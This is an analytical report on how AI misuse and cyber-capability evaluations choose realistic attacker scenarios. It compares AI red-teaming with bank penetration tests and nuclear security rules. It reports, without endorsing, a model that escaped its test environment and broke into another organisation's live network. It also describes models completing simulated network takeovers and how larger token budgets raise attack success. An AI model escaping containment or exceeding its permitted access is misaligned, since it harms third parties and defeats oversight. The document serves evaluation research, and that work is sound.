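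Even with a complete comparison, someone would have to decide whether an evaluation should represent the usual attack or the worst one before a threat intelligence provider could say whether its scenarios were biased. Guru and colleagues found that moving from machine to machine inside a network made up 0.7% of the activity they recorded, and 54 of the 832 users sought help with it. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users, and no other technique was as good a sign of a dangerous user. Anthropic designed the score, so part of this link may come from how it weighs such techniques. An evaluation that copied the frequencies would almost leave this step out, while one designed around the most dangerous attackers would make it central.

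## Anchoring: whether testers are limited by their own assumptions

Scoring rules and recycled tasks explain part of scenario bias, but testers' habits of thought may also contribute. Hielkema and Kleijmeer want a separate party to write the scenarios because testers prefer approaches they know. Psychologists have studied two effects that could produce this preference.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first idea or familiar example when making later judgements. In the classic experiment, described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

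Professional experience doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 proposed about eight.

Design fixation is a related effect in which people shown an example keep reproducing its features, including the bad ones. Participants in a 1991 study by David Jansson and Steven Smith had to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Those who saw an example with these features tended to include them anyway. In 2010, Julie Linsey and colleagues found the same effect among university staff who taught engineering design. The staff were only partly aware of it. Extra material that presented the problem in other ways reduced the effect.

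Both effects could plausibly occur in security testing. A tester might set an attacker's budget close to the figure in the last evaluation, or plan another phishing attack because the previous one worked. But these experiments involved short tasks, and none of the participants were security testers. A tester who spends twelve weeks attacking a bank finds out which ideas fail and has time to try others, so both effects could be much weaker.

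### When several teams study the same system

Research on threat modelling is closer to the testers' work. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) examined how 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper system. Every team received the same documentation of about 50 pages and the same training in STRIDE, a Microsoft method for finding security threats. Its catalogue groups possible threats into six categories, such as impersonating a user or making a service unavailable. Two of the researchers checked each team's list of threats against the catalogue.

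The teams found between 8 and 53 valid threats. On average they found 21.1 and overlooked 38.7. Each team could choose to analyse the whole system or only the part that certain users dealt with, but this choice explains little of the difference:

| Part of the system | Valid threats found by each team |
|---|---|
| Used by journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 |
| Used by readers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 |
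| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 |

Extra effort doesn't explain it either, because the researchers found no link between the hours a team worked and the number of valid threats it listed.

These counts don't directly show how much the lists overlapped, but the team with 53 probably found most of what the other two teams on its part of the system found. A threat counted as valid only if it matched the catalogue, and that team missed only two of the catalogue's threats that applied to its part. If so, the three teams differed mainly in how much they missed, not in how they thought someone would attack.

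The study is good evidence that a single team can miss most of the threats, at least if its members are students. It is weak evidence of anchoring, because a careless team and a team that stuck to its first idea would both hand in a short list.

Even experiments that compare the same two methods can give opposite results. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared student teams that looked for threats component by component with teams that examined the interactions between components. The teams that examined interactions found valid threats faster and made fewer mistakes. In the original experiment, the teams that worked component by component had done better on both measures.

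There is less evidence about professionals. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, asked 12 security experts to brainstorm threats to two medical devices. Formal methods recommend working through a list in order, but the experts did not. *The Devil is in the Detail*, Tufts University's summary of a talk on such interviews, reports the speaker's evidence that experts with different backgrounds focused on different things. This is closer to the assumption behind the argument for an independent scenario writer, because it suggests that experience influences which threats people notice. But 12 interviews cannot show how large the effect is, or whether the experts would have missed the same threats in a real project with colleagues to correct them.

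### How far AI evaluations depend on the people who design them

CSET (2025) calls red-teaming of AI models "highly subjective" in an article based on a workshop with researchers, companies and officials. A developer's initial prediction about what its model might do in the world influences whom it recruits, which scenarios they test and what it does about the results. CSET warns that this can leave blind spots, or produce a team whose expertise does not match the purpose of the test.

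In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials. The interviewees had worked on 16 different trials, seven of which dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

One interviewee explained that researchers have to restrict the attacker to certain routes to study anything. A model that gives no advantage on one route may still help on another. The researchers' initial assumptions about the route therefore limit what they can discover, however carefully they run the trial.

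The choice of participants also affects the results. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same task and get different results because one had recruited people who were used to chatbots.

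Zhang points out that a short trial can also underestimate an attacker who would have weeks, because participants may spend the first part of a session learning how the test environment works. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a whole project. Readers then can't tell whether two results differ because of the models or because of the trials.

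Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a laboratory trial in which beginners showed no significant benefit from AI in completing all three core tasks, but showed signs of a modest benefit on individual tasks, such as fewer attempts.

Zhang also cites RAND researchers who warn that very small differences in participants' expertise and resources can change the results of biology evaluations in large and unexpected ways. Together with the interviews, this makes it likely that different evaluators would reach different results. But Paskov and colleagues collected interviewees' experiences and did not measure how much results vary. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so they also learned little about how developers design their own trials.

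The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gave scenarios to some testers and let others write their own, but none of the studies described here did this. The case for separating scenario writing from testing therefore relies on laboratory findings about anchoring and evidence that different people produce different tests. This case is reasonable, but it doesn't show that testers would find more if somebody else wrote their scenarios.

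### Why TIBER-EU prefers outsiders

The ECB notes that, besides a fresh view of the firm, external testers may bring more resources and more up-to-date skills. Internal testers' knowledge of the defences can distort a test in either direction. They may avoid an alarm that would have caught a real attacker, or dismiss a route because they assume the defenders are watching it.

A developer's staff could have the same problem when they test safeguards they or their colleagues built. They know roughly what the filters look for, while an outsider would have to find out by trial and error.

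The ECB recommends that firms using internal testers add at least one experienced manager from outside, who can question assumptions that the others share. This costs less than hiring a whole external team. But the firm's policy must require every internal tester to have worked there, or at an IT provider in the same group, for at least the previous 12 months, so none of them can be new to the firm.

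These arguments are mostly about familiarity with the target, and they say little about the habits external testers bring. A company that has broken into ten banks by deceiving the helpdesk may begin by calling the helpdesk at the eleventh too, even if it is unfamiliar with that bank.

### When the supplied scenario becomes the anchor

A scenario from a threat intelligence provider is also an example shown to testers before they start. In the experiments on design fixation, participants copied features of an example the researchers had given them. Taken at face value, those experiments are better evidence against supplying a scenario than for it. Testers may also trust the scenario more than their own ideas because it comes from specialists and an authority has approved it.

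The students' threat lists hint that a supplied framework can direct attention. STRIDE's catalogue has more entries for tampering with data, disclosing information and disrupting a service than for its other three categories, and the teams found more threats of those kinds, perhaps partly because there were more to find. But a team that relied on the catalogue had little reason to look for threats missing from it, and the researchers would not have counted such threats as valid.

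Detailed instructions can also stop testers from following up what they discover. Suppose a scenario describes criminals who enter a bank through a supplier, and the testers notice halfway through that a forgotten server would let them in directly. If they must keep to the supplier route, they will imitate the criminals faithfully but leave a serious weakness unexplored. The title of the medical device study quotes an expert who was not allowed to go down certain "rabbit holes". That expert had not been given an attack scenario, but testers with strict instructions could easily have the same complaint.

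The provider may be anchored as well. The ECB wants it to receive the firm's own threat assessment and, if relevant and feasible, the intelligence reports from earlier TIBER tests. These reports save time, but they show the provider what its predecessors considered important before it has formed its own view. A firm could change providers for every test, as the ECB recommends, and still get similar scenarios because each provider had read the previous one's report.

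TIBER-EU deals with the problem of rigid instructions fairly well because testers can change their route and work with the provider to update the scenarios during the attack. They may also enter through any part of the firm's IT infrastructure, even if their final target is one particular system. In the example of the forgotten server, they could ask the control team and the test manager to approve a change of plan.

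The scheme does less to prevent anchoring on the attacker, because testers can change the route much more easily than they can switch between criminals and a hostile state. Using at least three scenarios with different attackers helps, and scenario-X leaves room for one that has no precedent. Still, the provider's first long list largely determines which attackers anyone considers.

Supporters of separate roles can argue that everyone starts from some assumption, so it is better to start from one based on evidence. This seems right when the threat intelligence provider knows about recent attacks that the testers have never seen. It is less convincing when the provider mainly repeats last year's report, because the testers might do better with their own ideas.

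Testers' freedom also depends on the kind of AI evaluation. A red-teamer can abandon an unpromising idea, and a model attacking a simulated network can choose its own route. A fixed set of questions can't adapt to the model's behavior, so a mistaken assumption by its author affects every answer.

### Cheaper ways to reduce the problem

One alternative is to use several teams that do not see each other's work. In the student study, only two of the ten teams found more than half of the threats that applied to them. Picking one team at random would have given a 20% chance of getting one of those two, and picking three would have given a 53% chance of getting at least one. These figures only roughly illustrate the benefit, because the teams did not all analyse the same part of the system. Combining the teams' lists might have helped further if the weaker teams had missed different threats.

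However, teams with the same training may share the same blind spots, and all ten had attended the same course and used the same catalogue. The interviews with medical device experts suggest that teams with different backgrounds would be more useful. A TIBER-EU test typically has only one intelligence provider and one team of testers, so it relies on discussion between different specialists instead of comparing independent attempts at the same task.

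Evaluators can also write down their assumptions before the test, as Zhang proposes, including how much effort they will put into elicitation. To imitate an attacker with basic skills, they might try simple rewordings of prompts, while to imitate an expert they might also retrain the model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested asking experts and decision-makers beforehand how well a task represents the real danger, and recording what they expect each result to mean.

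Writing the assumptions down makes it harder to change the imagined attacker after an awkward result and lets outsiders criticise the choice before the test begins. But it does not improve the initial choice, and a team that has publicly committed to a poor one may be less willing to abandon it. Evaluators would need a way to change the attacker profile openly when they learn something new, much as TIBER-EU's testers can change an approved plan.

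Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that organisations build shared libraries of test tasks. This would spread the cost and could cover more routes than any one team would think of. But if everyone adopted the same few tasks, coverage could narrow, because one group's assumptions would influence the whole field.

CSET suggests letting a limited group of users try a model before its general release, and inviting the public to help red-team it. Ordinary users may do things that no specialist predicted, and developers can tell their testers what they learn. But most volunteers are not attackers, and a capable criminal has little reason to reveal a good method. A larger and more varied group can suggest more ways to misuse a model, but identifying the ones real attackers are likely to try still requires evidence from outside the test.

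## Attacker realism: what threat intelligence can and cannot foresee

Evidence about past attackers can show whether a test gives its simulated attacker a realistic amount of money, time, skill and help. Zhang's paper collects published figures of this kind, and evaluators can compare some of them directly with the limits they place on a model.

### Money and computing budgets

Most of the financial figures come from terrorism. Zhang relies mainly on a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and adds individual cases at the low and high ends of the range.

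| Operation | Approximate cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| Stabbing of a British member of parliament, 2010 | $75 at most |
| Nearly all of the 40 European plots | Under $50,000 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $900,000 |
| Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked in 1995 | $69 million |

Most of these sums are large compared with the cost of running a model. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular let models work on cyber tasks for much longer than usual. With AISI's limit set at 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were too hard for any model until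 the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

At $10 each, even $75 would pay for seven attempts, so a tight token limit would constrain almost no attacker on record. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a developer's danger threshold.

Even imprecise evidence about attackers' budgets is useful here, because AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An evaluator who misjudged an attacker's budget by a fifth would hardly change the result, but one who set it a hundred times too low would miss the gains from between six and seven doublings. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on longer simulated attacks, reports the same pattern across seven models, with no sign that extra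 computing stopped helping.

The pattern may not hold for every kind of task. In a later update, the AI Security Institute reported that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But it had earlier pointed to results from METR suggesting that on some of these tasks, performance stops improving at very large budgets. These results also don't show whether a larger budget would make a model more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon, who also has to do the laboratory work.

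Evaluators can have a good reason to set a tight token limit. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models released at different times, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the measure. An evaluator who wants to follow progress over time and also imitate a real attacker may have to run the same tasks twice, with different token budgets.

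### Time, skill and organisation

Figures on time are harder to use. Zhang takes planning times from a database of American terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016, of which only 272 out of 1,360 contained usable dates. When Zhang divides these into quarters, the quickest quarter took up to 20 days, the next up to 95, and the slowest more than 285. (Zhang also describes 20 to 95 days as the middle half of the cases, which does not fit this division.)

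For cyberattacks, Zhang uses Mandiant's median of 14 days from intrusion to discovery, but the times vary widely. About 42% of intrusions were discovered within a week, while about 12% went undiscovered for more than six months. A two-week test would represent neither group well.

More basically, Mandiant measured how long it took someone to notice the intruder, which depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, rather than how long the intruder needed. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper from a French non-profit, cites a very different figure from the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose investigators found a median of 72 minutes between break-in and the removal of data in the fastest intrusions they had reviewed. An evaluator could therefore cite incident reports to justify giving a model either an hour or a fortnight.

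Fourteen days would be long enough for about 22 consecutive attacks on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours. But on a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the operation. A test designer would learn more from evidence about which actions get intruders caught than from the median alone.

Zhang's evidence on organisation comes from a study that sorted 254 terrorism cases by group structure, including whether the group had leaders, specialised roles and a central command. This helps an evaluator judge whether one participant working alone can stand in for a group of twenty who divide the work. The scale for skill with AI has a weaker basis. Zhang adapted it from a standard vocabulary for labelling hackers and checked it against AI courses. That is a sensible way to rank skills, but it doesn't show which attackers have them, so an evaluator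 could not use it to estimate, say, how many criminal groups can retrain a model.

Zhang treats the time figures as rough proxies and expects AI to shorten attackers' timetables, so the scale includes attackers who take less than a day. This precaution is sensible because most of the people in these records worked without AI. Their budgets and timetables show what an attack used to require, and a dangerous model might change those requirements.

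### What investigators miss

Threat intelligence covers only what somebody has noticed. The Paris Peace Forum explains why nobody is likely to notice the whole of an attack that involves AI.

Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a program that steals passwords, then uses the program against a hospital. The model's developer may see the request, but it probably won't learn whether the program worked or who the victim was. The company that monitors the hospital's network may see the intruder move between machines, but it can't see what the intruder asked the model. The company that protects the hospital's individual computers may catch the program running and learn which files it touched, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the program.

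Developers' reports on misuse are limited by what each developer can see. Anthropic's study of banned accounts, for example, covers only people who used Anthropic's models. Google is better placed than most because it also learns from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, but it can't see what attackers ask other companies' models.

Open-weight models are even harder to observe. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, after which its developer sees almost nothing. The Forum believes malicious users are moving towards these models. It also describes a grey market in which resellers create large numbers of fraudulent accounts with mainstream AI services and sell anonymous access to them. The developer may still see the requests from these accounts, but not which customer made them.

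A fall in the misuse a developer records could mean that attackers have given up or that they have moved to models it doesn't monitor. Running a private copy of a model takes some skill, so the more capable attackers may be the first to disappear from developers' records, and the loss of evidence is probably uneven. A threat intelligence provider that relied heavily on those records could describe attackers less skilled than the ones evaluators should worry about.

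Sharing records would help, but the Forum accepts that even the combined evidence might not show whether AI made a difference. The white paper cites an industry estimate that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025. That estimate counts how often attackers used AI, but the Forum thinks how much they gained from it matters more. There is no agreed standard for labelling an incident as AI-related. During an intrusion, a defender needs to stop it and has little reason to investigate who or what wrote the code. INTERPOL, which contributed to the white paper, adds that AI may be only one element of a larger criminal scheme.

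The Forum planned to bring the evidence together in an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, with the first edition due at its November 2026 meeting. It is unclear whether the index came out on schedule. It was to combine what participating organisations already publish or choose to contribute, including developers' records of abuse, data on which software flaws attackers are exploiting, and prices on criminal markets. Each participant would keep control of its confidential data.

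Such an index could fill some of the gaps in any one company's view, but a yearly edition would quickly become outdated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold between yearly editions. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

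### Attacks with almost no record

The record is thinnest for chemical and biological attacks meant to kill large numbers of people. Zhang uses past operations to set the scale for money, and only one of them, Aum Shinrikyo's, was a programme to make a weapon for such an attack. Zhang calls the top of the scale preliminary because expensive operations are rare and it is hard to reconstruct how the attackers paid for them.

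A single case gives a scenario writer little guidance. An evaluator who copied Aum Shinrikyo would imagine an attacker with $69 million, while one who copied the typical European plot would imagine one with less than a thousandth of that. Both could say their scenario was based on evidence, but the tests would need to be quite different. A rich group can hire experts and buy equipment, whereas a poor one might hope the model could make up for some of what it lacks.

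The small number of cases is also hard to interpret, because a count of past attacks can't show whether very few people want to carry out such an attack or more people want to but lack the knowledge. Zhang cites research that identifies practical know-how that people can't easily learn from written instructions as a major constraint on weapons programmes. If missing knowledge has kept the number of attacks low, a model that supplied it could make them more frequent, and the past would be a poor guide to the future. If few people have the motive, the same model would change much less.

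Capability tests have not settled the matter either. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even extensive evaluations could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that a clear answer about the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible to get.

### The case for testing capabilities first

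If evidence about attackers comes late and is almost absent for the worst attacks, evaluators may do better to start with the model. They would first find out what it can do, then ask who might use that ability. They could discover a danger before any attacker had shown interest in it.

The strongest example from early 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which in April completed the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s simulated takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expected a larger budget to produce better results.

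Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network that used ordinary office technology, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Later tests detected a large improvement in a newer version of the model, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and completed the company network attack in six of ten. GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, showed a similar ability, completing the company network attack in three of its ten attempts.

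The Zero Energy range followed in December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model also built and repaired its own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Capability testing gave an early warning here, but the test's designers also find it difficult to look ahead, and they had underestimated the next models.

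In the most striking case, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected.

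Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. Neither reason depends on knowing who the attacker would be. A mathematical weakness in a widely used system is worth fixing whether a criminal gang or a hostile state would have found it first.

### Whether past attackers would have suggested the same tests

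A threat intelligence provider could probably have foreseen the simulated network attack. Human intruders have long taken over company networks by moving from machine to machine, so the provider could have written much of the scenario from ordinary incident reports. By April 2026, it could also have drawn on the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which AI did much of the work. Only a test, however, could show whether a model could complete the whole attack alone.

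A later incident is harder to fit into a scheme built around human attackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, an AI model had found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from its test environment and broken into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. If the account is right, no criminal or spy planned the intrusion, so a threat intelligence provider could have studied every known hacking group without coming across an attacker of this kind.

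A record of successful attacks would have been a poor guide in the case of cryptography. The tests of banks showed how far an attacker can get with weak passwords and easily deceived staff, and someone who can get in that way has little need to break the cryptography. A list of scenarios ranked by frequency would therefore probably have put cryptography near the bottom or left it out. The same problem affects part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers "novel strategies for cyberattacks", because intelligence providers have no past cases of a truly new strategy to study.

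A record of what attackers wanted would have been more helpful. States have tried to read each other's coded messages for centuries, and governments developed the post-quantum standards to protect against powerful quantum computers before any attacker was known to have one. An intelligence provider that considered the ambitions of hostile states as well as their past successes would have had good reason to suggest testing models on cryptography. The joint statement instead traces the tests to the practice among cryptographers of trusting a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it.

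These cases are not a fair sample of capability testing. They are well known because the tests found something alarming, and tests that found nothing attract less attention. Nobody can list the dangers that evaluators never thought to test for. The cases show that starting from capabilities can reveal threats that incident reports would miss or reveal too late, but they don't show how often this happens.

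Evaluators who start from capabilities still have to choose what kind of attacker to assume. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network from the start and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. An attacker who still had to break in, or who feared being noticed, might have got much less from the same model. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

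### Intelligence about attacks that have not happened

Supporters of intelligence-led testing can reply that in good intelligence work, analysts use what they know about attackers' aims and resources, as well as past incidents, to judge what attackers might do next. In June 2026, Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026) reported a warning from Western agencies about future attacks. IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026) identifies the agencies as the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance's intelligence chiefs urged organisations to strengthen their defences before attacks became too fast for existing controls.

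This shows that intelligence agencies look ahead, but it is weaker evidence that they could have chosen the right tests in advance. The warning came more than two months after AISI announced the Mythos Preview result, so capability tests may have influenced the agencies' view of the threat, rather than the other way round. Testers given only a general warning must also decide which attacker to imitate and what help that attacker would want from a model.

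Zhang's attacker profiles offer a more specific way to look ahead, because they can describe people who have not yet acted. An evaluator can combine evidence from different sources, for example by imagining that a known type of criminal group has a new model and asking which obstacle the model would remove. TIBER-EU allows similar reasoning in scenario-X. But such a scenario depends more on the provider's judgement than on facts others can check. Two competent providers could disagree about it, and there might be no incident to show which was right.

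Part of the disagreement between the two approaches disappears if evaluators treat plausibility, performance and observed use as separate questions. Intelligence about motives and resources can offer evidence on whether someone would plausibly want to carry out an attack, even without a precedent. Testing can show whether a model performs well enough to help. Finding out whether anyone is already using it that way requires monitoring after release, which has all the gaps that the Paris Peace Forum describes.

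What models can do in tests and what attackers do with them can differ widely. In July 2026, the Forum noted that a model had completed an entire network attack without human help in a controlled test, while most observed attackers still directed the AI themselves or gave it only partial independence. It warned against confusing the two findings. An evaluator who looked only at observed use would have underestimated what models could do, and one who looked only at test performance might have assumed that fully autonomous attacks were already common.

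Epoch AI describes a dispute in which this distinction matters. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the prediction that such a model would quickly cause one. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities, because its safeguards may have worked, attackers may have needed time to adapt, or the benchmarks may have measured the wrong skills. Each explanation calls for a different next step. If the safeguards worked, evaluators should test how easily an attacker could get around them. If attackers were slow to adapt, intelligence about which groups were building tools around the model would be more useful than another benchmark.

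## Who could supply the intelligence, and how independent they would be

AI evaluators could get evidence about attackers from developers' own threat intelligence teams, commercial security firms, government agencies, or coalitions that pool reports. Each sees only part of an attack, so a good scenario would probably draw on more than one. They also have different reasons to make the list of threats longer or shorter. A developer, for example, may want a shorter list because each extra attacker can mean another test, a stronger safeguard or a later release.

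| Supplier | Who pays | Reason to keep the list short | Reason to make it long | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | Fewer tests and safeguards | A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one | Google's records of AI misuse, which shaped Google DeepMind's cyber tests |
| Commercial firm | Customers, possibly including the developer | Keeping the developer as a client | Selling protection | Irregular's scenarios, based on real incidents |
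| Government agency | Taxpayers | Helping national AI companies, or hiding what the agency knows | Larger budgets and more powers | AISI, which can use secret information but also runs the tests |
| Coalition | Usually members or donors | Members can hold back embarrassing cases | A serious threat makes the coalition look necessary | None yet for INTAiC, the Paris Peace Forum's coalition |

These are plausible incentives, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of these suppliers slants its list.

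Google's work is the best public example of intelligence shaping an evaluation, but it is also the least independent, because Google was testing its own model. A developer's team has one advantage over any outsider, because it can see how people try to misuse the model being tested. But the developer decides how much of that information to share.

Commercial firms can have incentives both to exaggerate AI threats and to play them down. The Paris Peace Forum cites an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, an estimate from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them. The figure may still be right, but CrowdStrike benefits if it alarms customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also now give selected security companies early or privileged access to their models for defensive work. A company that has or wants this access has a reason not to annoy the developer, even if the developer never pays it for a threat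 report.

Government agencies don't need developers as customers, and they can see secret intelligence that no company has. But they have their own interests. An agency might leave out a method it uses itself, or play down a threat because ministers want the country's AI industry to grow. Secrecy would make such omissions hard to notice.

INTAiC's founders want industry, public agencies, international organisations and civil society to take part on equal terms, so that no single interest controls the result. Its planned index could include attacks that developers seldom see, such as those on hospitals, charities and local governments. But contributions are voluntary, so a developer could withhold the most relevant case. Someone else would also have to turn the index into test scenarios, because it is meant to inform policymakers. The Frontier Model Forum would be even less independent, because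 its members include the developers whose models need testing.

### When the tested firm hires the provider

In CBEST and TIBER-EU, the tested firm chooses and pays the threat intelligence provider. A provider that wants more work from the firm could be tempted to write scenarios the firm will like. The authorities advise firms to change providers between tests, which weakens this temptation because a provider that expects to be replaced has less to gain from pleasing the firm.

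The main protection comes from people the bank doesn't control. Under CBEST, the provider needs accreditation before a firm can hire it. The Bank of England also expects firms to hand over the test documents without redactions, unless they are separately required to redact them. The provider therefore knows that the regulator will read its work, and it can raise any problems in a feedback session with the regulator at the end of the test. In TIBER-EU, the authority can block a contract or reject the intelligence report, which serves a similar purpose.

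AI evaluations have no established equivalent of either check. An accreditation body could examine whether a supplier understands both attackers and AI models, and an authority could refuse a scenario that was too easy. The authority would need enough knowledge to contradict the supplier and enough power to make the developer accept its decision.

Frontier developers in the United States may soon be paying external safety auditors without anyone checking whom they hire or what the auditors examine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given these developers until 31 December to hire such auditors. Hiring an auditor makes a developer's test more independent only if somebody also makes those checks.

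### How the US nuclear regulator defines the attacker

By contrast, the regulator defines the attacker for all American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a "design basis threat", which specifies the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. In mock attacks on the plants, the attacking team must stay within this definition.

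The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the definition after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the process generally logical. The NRC doesn't gather intelligence itself, so its threat assessment staff worked from other agencies' reports. They asked what kinds of groups had used a weapon or tactic, how often, in what sort of country, and how well defended the targets were. They then used the answers to draft a new definition.

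In January 2003, the staff sent the draft to interested parties, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The institute objected to several weapons and to the size of the vehicle bomb, citing both likelihood and cost. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that.

The staff who were analysing the intelligence also collected these objections. They then dropped several of the weapons that the industry opposed and reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed. But they kept the possibility of a violent insider, and they kept one disputed weapon because terrorists had used it widely for decades. The NRC's commissioners later removed two weapons, although the staff had strong intelligence for including them.

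NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO concluded that the process had nonetheless made it appear that the industry's view of what it could afford to stop had influenced the account of what terrorists might do. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group POGO, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the review revealed "inappropriate influence". GAO's evidence supports the suspicion of industry influence but doesn't prove it, and the number of attackers, one of the most important parts of the definition, stayed as the staff had recommended.

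A comparison in the same review adds some weight to the suspicion. The Department of Energy's own definition, written for government sites that faced a similar danger, used similar intelligence on the number of attackers but included several weapons that the NRC had left out. The department was setting rules for its own sites, while the NRC was setting them for private companies that would have to pay to meet them. Still, the two agencies may have judged the evidence differently.

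GAO also objected that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what was reasonable to expect of a private security force. It accepted that they could consider this, but without criteria it was hard to tell whether they had removed a weapon because terrorists were unlikely to use it or because guards could not be expected to stop it.

AI evaluators could easily confuse two reasons for leaving hostile states off a developer's list of attackers. The developer might believe that states would gain little from the model, or that no company could keep a determined state out. Intelligence can help assess the first reason, but the second is about how much responsibility a private company should bear. US nuclear rules are at least explicit about part of that responsibility. Since 1967, they have not required plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States", an exemption that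 officials originally wrote with a possible Cuban attack in mind.

### What happened after the review

According to GAO, the NRC changed its process so that the threat staff would give senior managers an initial assessment before the staff had any responsibility for collecting feedback, and another branch would look at the feedback first. This resembles TIBER-EU's limits on testers' influence over the intelligence report.

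Congress had also intervened with a 2005 law that, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), required the NRC to consider 12 factors when it revised the definition, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. The final rule, issued in March 2007, explicitly added cyberattacks and attackers willing to die. It also clarified that the "enemy" exemption was meant for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO had asked for more than this. It wanted a list of the factors that would make a threat unreasonable to defend against and an explanation of how the commissioners would weigh them, but it still recorded the recommendation as implemented.

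In 2026 the NRC began to give plant operators a larger role again. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out regulator-led mock attacks by 2028. Operators will then run the exercises while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but operators, who had asked for more say, will help plan the attack. The NRC's Jeremy Groom argued that the change would make the scenarios more realistic because operators know their own plants best.

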